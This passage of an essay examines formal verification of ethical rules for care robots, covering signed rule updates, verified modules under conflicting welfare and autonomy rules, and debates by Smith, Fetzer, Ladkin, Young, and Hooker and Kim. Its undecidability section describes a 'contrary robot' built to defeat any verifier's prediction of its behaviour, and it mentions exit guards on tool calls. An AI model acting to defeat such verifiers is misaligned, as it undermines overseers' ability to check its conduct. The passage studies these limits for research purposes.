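Fixing the rules permanently in hardware prevents anyone from weakening them later, but also from correcting them. Calinescu and colleagues' original rule for a fallen person would have made the ALMI robot wait four minutes before calling for help if the person was unconscious, and in a permanent circuit that mistake would last as long as the robot. Limits on force suit permanent hardware better because they depend less on interpretation.

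Whoever approves updates to the rules can make the rules worse as well as repair them. A signed update could remove a patient's right to refuse help, and the robot would still pass secure boot and attestation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips could stop working unless they install an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This spreads repairs quickly, but it also lets the authority that signs updates shut down every device by not issuing one. Care robots could shut down this way by accident if their manufacturer went bankrupt.

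Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of control over AI chips could be abused, and propose that several major states approve each rule. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle separation of privilege, as when a bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys. For care robots, an update might need signatures from any three of five bodies: the manufacturer, a regulator, a hospital association, a patients' group and a testing laboratory. Two corrupt bodies could not then force a change, and an urgent repair could still go ahead if two bodies did not respond.

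Someone also has to decide who may change the approval procedure. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that finding out whether a person can open a file means checking whether that person can change its permissions, then whether they can change who may change them, and so on. Petrie and Aarne's design allows updates to alter the rules for accepting later updates, so three of the five bodies could agree once to let the manufacturer act alone from then on. Fixing the procedure in hardware would prevent this, but if three of the bodies shut down or lost their keys, nobody could update the robots again.

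## What a proof can and cannot say about the morality of rules

Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she refuses. Should the robot notify the nurse in charge? The machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson use a case like this, and Hooker and Kim discuss it in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* to criticise the Andersons' approach. Two care homes could have different rules for this case. Let *r* mean that the patient has refused, *h* that missing the dose would seriously harm her, and *n* that the robot notifies the nurse.

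- Welfare rules: *r* → *n*.
- Autonomy rules: *r* ∧ *h* → *n*, and *r* ∧ ¬*h* → ¬*n*.

Both rule sets are consistent, because in every situation the robot can avoid breaking a rule by at least one of its two options, notifying or staying silent. The first home installs a module that computes *n* = *r*. This module cannot break the welfare rule, because a violation requires *r* to be true and *n* false. The second home's module computes *n* = *r* ∧ *h*. It notifies whenever a refusal would cause serious harm and stays silent after any other refusal, so it cannot break either autonomy rule. A solver searching for a violation would return "unsatisfiable" for both modules.

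| Patient refused | Serious harm | Welfare module | Autonomy module |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | silent | silent |
| No | Yes | silent | silent |
| Yes | No | notifies | silent |
| Yes | Yes | notifies | notifies |

When the patient refuses a little extra comfort, the two verified modules do opposite things. Both have consistent rules and comply with them, so these properties give no reason to prefer one module over the other. A verified compiler, a verified processor and a tamper-proof enclosure would protect either module equally well. If a technician installed the modules in the wrong homes, trying to prove that each module follows its home's rules would reveal the mistake, but only because each home had already chosen its rules.

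Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that two institutions can run their reasoning engine with different priorities and get different decisions. They do not claim that a proof identifies the correct ethics.

Removing a contradiction leaves the same choice open. The care robot had to call after 30 seconds but also had to respect a refusal, and an exception to either rule would resolve the conflict. A solver will accept both repairs, even though the robot respects the refusal under one and calls anyway under the other.

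### From values to rules

People who agree on a value may still write a rule that fails to express it. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives a mathematical example in *The Limits of Correctness*. Somebody wants a program that splits a number *C* into two factors, and specifies that it must produce *A* and *B* with *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 still meets the revised specification.

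Ethical rules can fail in the same way. A care home that values consent might require its robot to obtain a "yes" before lifting anybody. The robot could obey this rule and still fail to respect consent, by asking forty times until an exhausted resident agrees.

Smith also asks whose intention a correct program is supposed to fulfil. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes it to mean nuclear weapons. Weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still have little to do with peace. A proof covers only the last step, by showing that the program matches a formal specification. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace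 the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since the proof shows that two formal descriptions agree.

He did think the exercise was worthwhile. Trying to construct a proof forces people to write down their assumptions, and they often find mistakes in the process.

### From rules to predicates

A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of a situation, such as *h* for serious harm. Two care homes could adopt the same autonomy rules and still treat patients differently if one counts a night of severe pain as serious harm and the other counts only what would put somebody in hospital. The proof is the same for both homes because it treats *h* only as true or false.

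The way designers attach values to predicates also matters. Dennis and Fisher report that the developers of the smart home that ruled out evacuation could not agree on how to fix it. The developers had attached the cost of electricity to the lights being on, which made the lights a bad means to a good end. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity consumption as a further consequence of the lights being on. The electricity still has a cost, but consuming it is no longer a means of escape, so the objection to evacuating disappears.

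The fire, the doctrine of double effect and the numbers −1 and +10 are the same in both models. Whether the house tries to save its residents depends on which of two causally connected predicates is assigned the −1, a choice on which few residents would have a view.

### From predicates to the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. Officers doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a correctness proof would not have helped, because nobody had put the moon in the model. In a milder case he mentions, some traffic lights detect vehicles by the metal in them, so a cyclist may wait at a red light that is working as designed.

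Proofs about ethical modules leave perception unverified in the same way. Smith concludes more generally that every model leaves things out, that a machine acts in the whole world rather than in the model, and that no theory covers the relation between the two. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulation is also built from a model.

Ladkin objects in *Limiting Program Verification* that if people had access to the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one, and Smith could not say that the radar system's model was bad. Ladkin also points out that some requirements are purely mathematical, such as finding the largest number that divides two others, and that in these cases the specification describes its subject exactly.

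For other systems, he suggests including assumptions about the world in the theorem. An engineer can prove "either the hardware has failed or the robot notifies the nurse" instead of "the robot notifies the nurse". The assumptions can also be about people, as in "if the operator follows the manual, the system behaves as specified". Such a theorem can be true without qualification, and it indicates whom to call when something goes wrong.

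But Ladkin found no similar device for requirements. The statement "Either the requirements are wrong or the robot does the right thing" would be useless, since no engineer could test whether the requirements are wrong. Ladkin and Smith agree that requirements are the weak point, and ethical requirements are much harder to specify than those for a program that computes the greatest common divisor.

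### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further than Smith and argued that verification could not guarantee what a program does even in principle. He rejected a view he attributed to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, that one can deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. Deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, he argued, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program is part of a causal system, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.

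In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. One of them, Nancy Leveson, later investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Fetzer answered that he had never called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee performance, but he accepted "relative" verification, whose conclusions about a machine depend on assumptions that experience has to support.

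The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests, since both accepted that a proof about a physical machine is conditional. They differed on how much that matters. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise reports a reply from Bevier and two colleagues, who worked down to single logic gates. They conceded that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical function, but said the difference is small enough to ignore. They argued that anyone who denies that we can learn about the gate from the function would have to give up physics as well.

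Barwise, a logician, thought this was roughly right. Applied mathematics always works through a model that fits its subject more or less well. A theorem about the model justifies a belief about the subject if there is good evidence that the model fits. He thought models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and understand how they work.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that no running program can be proved to meet any specification. Some specifications, such as "The robot notifies the nurse or it does not", are logically true, so every program meets them. This argument doesn't help with ethical rules, though, because a rule has to exclude some behavior.

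Barwise's answer is more useful for an ethical module because the quality of the fit varies so much between the module's parts. Engineers can measure the voltages at which a gate switches, test millions of gates and state an error rate. To do the same for "the patient refuses", they would need an agreed account of what counts as refusing, including whether a patient has refused if she says no and then holds out her hand for the pill. Fetzer's objection is therefore weak when applied to the gates but much stronger when applied to the inputs. It doesn't apply to the choice between the welfare and autonomy rules, which would remain even if every gate and sensor were perfect.

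### Undecidability

A different kind of objection comes from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do. Its best-known result is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

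The property "never phones during a ban" is undecidable. For any program *M*, one can build a robot that runs *M* in the background and phones during a ban if *M* ever stops. This robot breaks the rule if and only if *M* stops, so a checker that could judge every robot could also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

Unlike the programs in the textbook theorem, robots have to keep responding to their surroundings, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) adapted the argument in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. Their robot senses, plans and acts in a repeating cycle. In each cycle it behaves ethically and advances *M* by 100 steps. If *M* stops, the robot switches to a program that sometimes behaves unethically. The proof requires unlimited memory because *M* may need more and more space as it runs. Real robots have limited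 memory, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Their second theorem does without unlimited memory. It concerns a verifier that has to predict whether one robot's message to another will be ethical. Suppose the second robot faces a dilemma in which, according to the verifier's own standard, advising it to go left is ethical and advising it to go right is not. A contrary robot then works as follows:

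1. It reads the program of the robot it is about to advise.
2. It asks the verifier whether a robot with that program would give ethical advice here.
3. If the verifier answers yes, it advises going right. If the verifier answers no, it advises going left.

When two copies of the contrary robot meet, one queries the verifier about a robot with their shared program, then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. Any prediction is therefore wrong. The argument does not depend on how the verifier works, so it rules out even a verifier that is not an algorithm.

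The result depends on several assumptions that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann set out. They assume that robots can read one another's programs and internal states, and can consult the verifier while deciding. They also assume that designers may combine programs freely, so the contrary robot counts as a legitimate robot, and that the verifier must always answer yes or no, never "I don't know".

The modules in the two care homes escape both theorems. Each has two yes/no inputs, no memory and no access to a verifier, so checking four situations settles everything. So do larger modules with finitely many states. Designers have two further ways out:

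- A regulator can accept only programs that come with a proof. Nobody could supply one for the contrary robot, so it would never reach a patient. The regulator would also turn away some harmless programs whose designers could not find a proof.
- A guard can inspect the message itself before the robot sends it. The contrary robot defeats a prediction by changing its mind afterwards, but a guard at the exit does not have to predict anything. This is how Soteria's monitor treats tool calls.

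van Leeuwen and Wiedermann reach part of this conclusion themselves, and recommend limiting which programs designers may use. Their other suggestion is less convincing. They say that ethical laws should leave no room for "meaningful alternative opinions", as when a rule for trolley problems always puts the passengers first, or as in chess. But their theorem applies whenever a robot could send one message that satisfies the rule and another that does not. A robot could still advise sacrificing the passengers, or making an illegal move with a bishop. A clearer rule is easier to apply, but only a rule that no available message could break would fall outside the theorem.

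They also think their result partly confirms the claim by Charisi and colleagues that full formal verification is probably unrealistic. Charisi's group cited practical complexity and non-symbolic components, such as neural networks, but the contrary robot involves neither.

### Complexity and information

Young uses two other branches of mathematics to argue that a software specification alone can never make a machine safe. The first argument concerns computing time and is based on a problem Young defines called semantic self-verification, in which a system must determine whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under a set of constraints. In a simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings. "Harm" might include distress or mean only injury, and "consent" might have to be spoken or might include a nod. The constraints limit which meanings can go together,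 and the system must determine whether any combination satisfies them all.

Young proved that this problem is NP-complete by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into it. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but the time needed to find one may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

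The result concerns the worst case. Twenty ambiguous terms have about a million combinations, which a computer can list, and the solvers described earlier are designed for larger problems of this kind. A solver uses heuristics to decide where to look next, but when it returns "unsatisfiable" it has excluded every combination. Young is therefore wrong to infer that any system that judges quickly must be using heuristics and leaving some cases unverified. On a hard instance, a solver may run out of time, and then the designers know that they have no answer.

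If a solver finds a combination of meanings that fits all the constraints, the rules have a consistent reading. A more serious limit is that this reading may not be the one intended by the people who wrote the rules.

Young's second argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the true answer to whether an act is harmful and *I* the specification's answer. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures in bits how uncertain the true answer is before anyone consults the specification. It is 1 bit if half of all cases are harmful, and 0 if they all have the same answer. The mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if *H*(*O*) > 0, then

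*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*)

so some of the concept always escapes the specification. By definition, however,

*I*(*O*;*I*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*I*)

where *H*(*O*|*I*) is the uncertainty that remains once the specification has answered. The inequality is therefore true exactly when *H*(*O*|*I*) > 0, which means that the specification sometimes leaves the true answer open. That is what the theorem was supposed to show. Having *H*(*O*) > 0 is not enough. If half of all cases are harmful and the specification gets every one right, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit, nothing remains uncertain, and the two sides are equal.

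Young derives the strict inequality from the "externality" of harm and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. That theorem gives only "less than or equal to", so the strictness would have to come from externality, which Young does not state as a mathematical condition.

Disagreement among people is one condition that would make Young's inequality hold. Suppose the specification uses only a description of each case, and people who read the same description sometimes give different answers. If *O* is the answer of a randomly chosen person, the description leaves *O* uncertain, and no specification based on the description, however long, can remove that uncertainty. A wise judge with the same description would face the same shortfall, because it comes from the people's disagreement. Young proposes to measure how much annotators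 disagree about ethical scenarios, which could show where this condition is met.

Young also suggests the ratio *I*(*O*;*I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of alignment. If half of all cases are harmful and the specification is wrong about 10% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the ratio is about 0.53. A robot that followed a specification with every label reversed would do as much harm as it could, yet that specification would score a perfect 1, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the correct labels.

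### Formal conditions with moral content

Some moral theories treat a few formal properties of rules as moral requirements in themselves, although these properties have looked morally neutral so far. Kant's universal law is the obvious example, and Gewirth also tried to show that an agent who denies other people's rights contradicts himself.

Hooker and Kim build a machine ethics on this idea. They start from the claim that people act for reasons, so that every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A good reason for one person is a good reason for anybody in the same position. Somebody who acts on a reason must therefore be able to believe that everybody could act on it without defeating its purpose. With *C* for the conditions, *A* for the act and *a* for the agent, a plan passes only if

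◇*P*(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)))

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and ⇒ means that the agent takes the conditions as sufficient reason for the act. Suppose a customer steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock up its watches and install cameras, and his plan would fail because he could no longer get away with it.

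Hooker and Kim also answer the tailoring objection, which Singh left open. An ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic. Few drivers are ever in that position, so the plan would pass. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he needs to be punctual and can get away with it. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true of his reasoning, and the plan fails under that description. Adding "when my name is John Doe" fails for the same reason, unless the person would act differently under another name.

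This moves the difficulty to finding out someone's reasons. That is somewhat easier with a machine, because the conditions are written in its rules. However, Hooker and Kim regard the programmer as the agent, so the programmer's reason for each condition is what counts, and that reason may not be written anywhere.

Equal treatment of like cases is simpler to check. A monitor that watches a single run cannot do it, but a solver can compare two copies of a module and search for two patients who have the same *r* and *h* but get different results. It finds no such pair for either care home, because only *r* and *h* affect the outcome. If a third home's module also notified the nurse about every refusal by a private patient, the solver would return two patients who have both refused and are in no serious danger, one private and one not. Whether paying privately is a relevant difference is a moral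 question, but the solver's result would alert the home's managers to it.

People who care about fairness have good reason to demand conditions like these, which exclude some rules but not enough to settle the original case. The welfare and autonomy rules both treat like patients alike, and both probably pass the universal test. If every care robot reported every refusal, some patients might hide their pills instead of refusing openly, but one could rationally believe that others would still refuse.

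Proofs can also improve the argument between the two homes. If a solver combines their rules and searches for situations in which every response breaks one of them, the only one it finds is a refusal without serious harm. The managers already agree about the other three rows of the table, so they do not have to debate autonomy and welfare in general. They can also see what their own rules imply. Under the welfare rules, for example, the robot reports a patient who skips a vitamin tablet, and a manager who finds that absurd has a reason to change the rule. According to Drechsler and Plump, verification makes ethical debate testable but does not make it unnecessary.

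### Who supplies the standard

The managers still have to judge the disputed case by some standard. The Andersons used the judgements of professional ethicists, who say which option is right in enough cases for a learning program to find a principle that fits their answers. The system scores each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and staying silent gets (0, −1, 2). For this kind of case, the program found that a carer should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if the decision would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons took the right answer here from a book by two biomedical ethicists, which favoured silence.

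Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions are inconsistent. Experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation affect people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that ethicists do no better than other people. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They admit in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not the quality of ethicists' intuitions.

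They also criticise the scores. Suppose a company could please its shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders benefit by 1 point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 or lower to rule out the false evidence. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. It is hard to see why the wrong done to her should depend on how many people profit from it.

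Inconsistent intuitions are hard to turn into rules, but formal tools can at least reveal the inconsistency. If ethicists favour silence in one case and notification in another with identical scores, no principle based on those scores alone can fit both answers. Either one answer is a mistake or the scores leave out something that matters. A solver can find such pairs of cases, but people have to decide which explanation is right.

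Hooker and Kim also rely on judgement. Their test depends on what it is rational to believe about a world in which everyone steals watches. Their principle of autonomy forbids a plan that interferes with somebody else's, and they do not analyse "interferes" because they consider it clear enough in practice. It is clear in their own example, where somebody means to cross the road when no cars are coming and a passer-by pulls her out of the way of a car she has not noticed. He has not interfered with her plan, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. It is less clear whether a robot interferes with a patient's plan to skip a dose by telling the nurse, who may then only ask about it.

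Stakeholders are the obvious alternative to ethicists, because they have to live with the rules. But they may disagree, and they may miss the consequences of what they approve, as in the smart home. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine that learns its users' values over time should check its current rules against standard scenarios and report any conflict with accepted standards. Somebody other than the user would have to write those scenarios.

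Law has an authority that a panel of ethicists or a group of residents lacks, and it has procedures for settling disputes and changing the rules. But it varies between countries and permits many things that are wrong. Smith adds that obedience is not always a legal defence. A soldier who follows an order to murder civilians can face a court martial, because armies expect soldiers to notice when an instruction no longer fits the situation. A module that provably follows its rules cannot notice this unless its designers foresaw the situation and wrote a rule for it.

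The Andersons argue that machines should not be allowed to decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not making a choice is itself a choice. In the case of the refused medicine, if the designers leave the question open, the robot will say nothing to the nurse, which is what the autonomy rules require.
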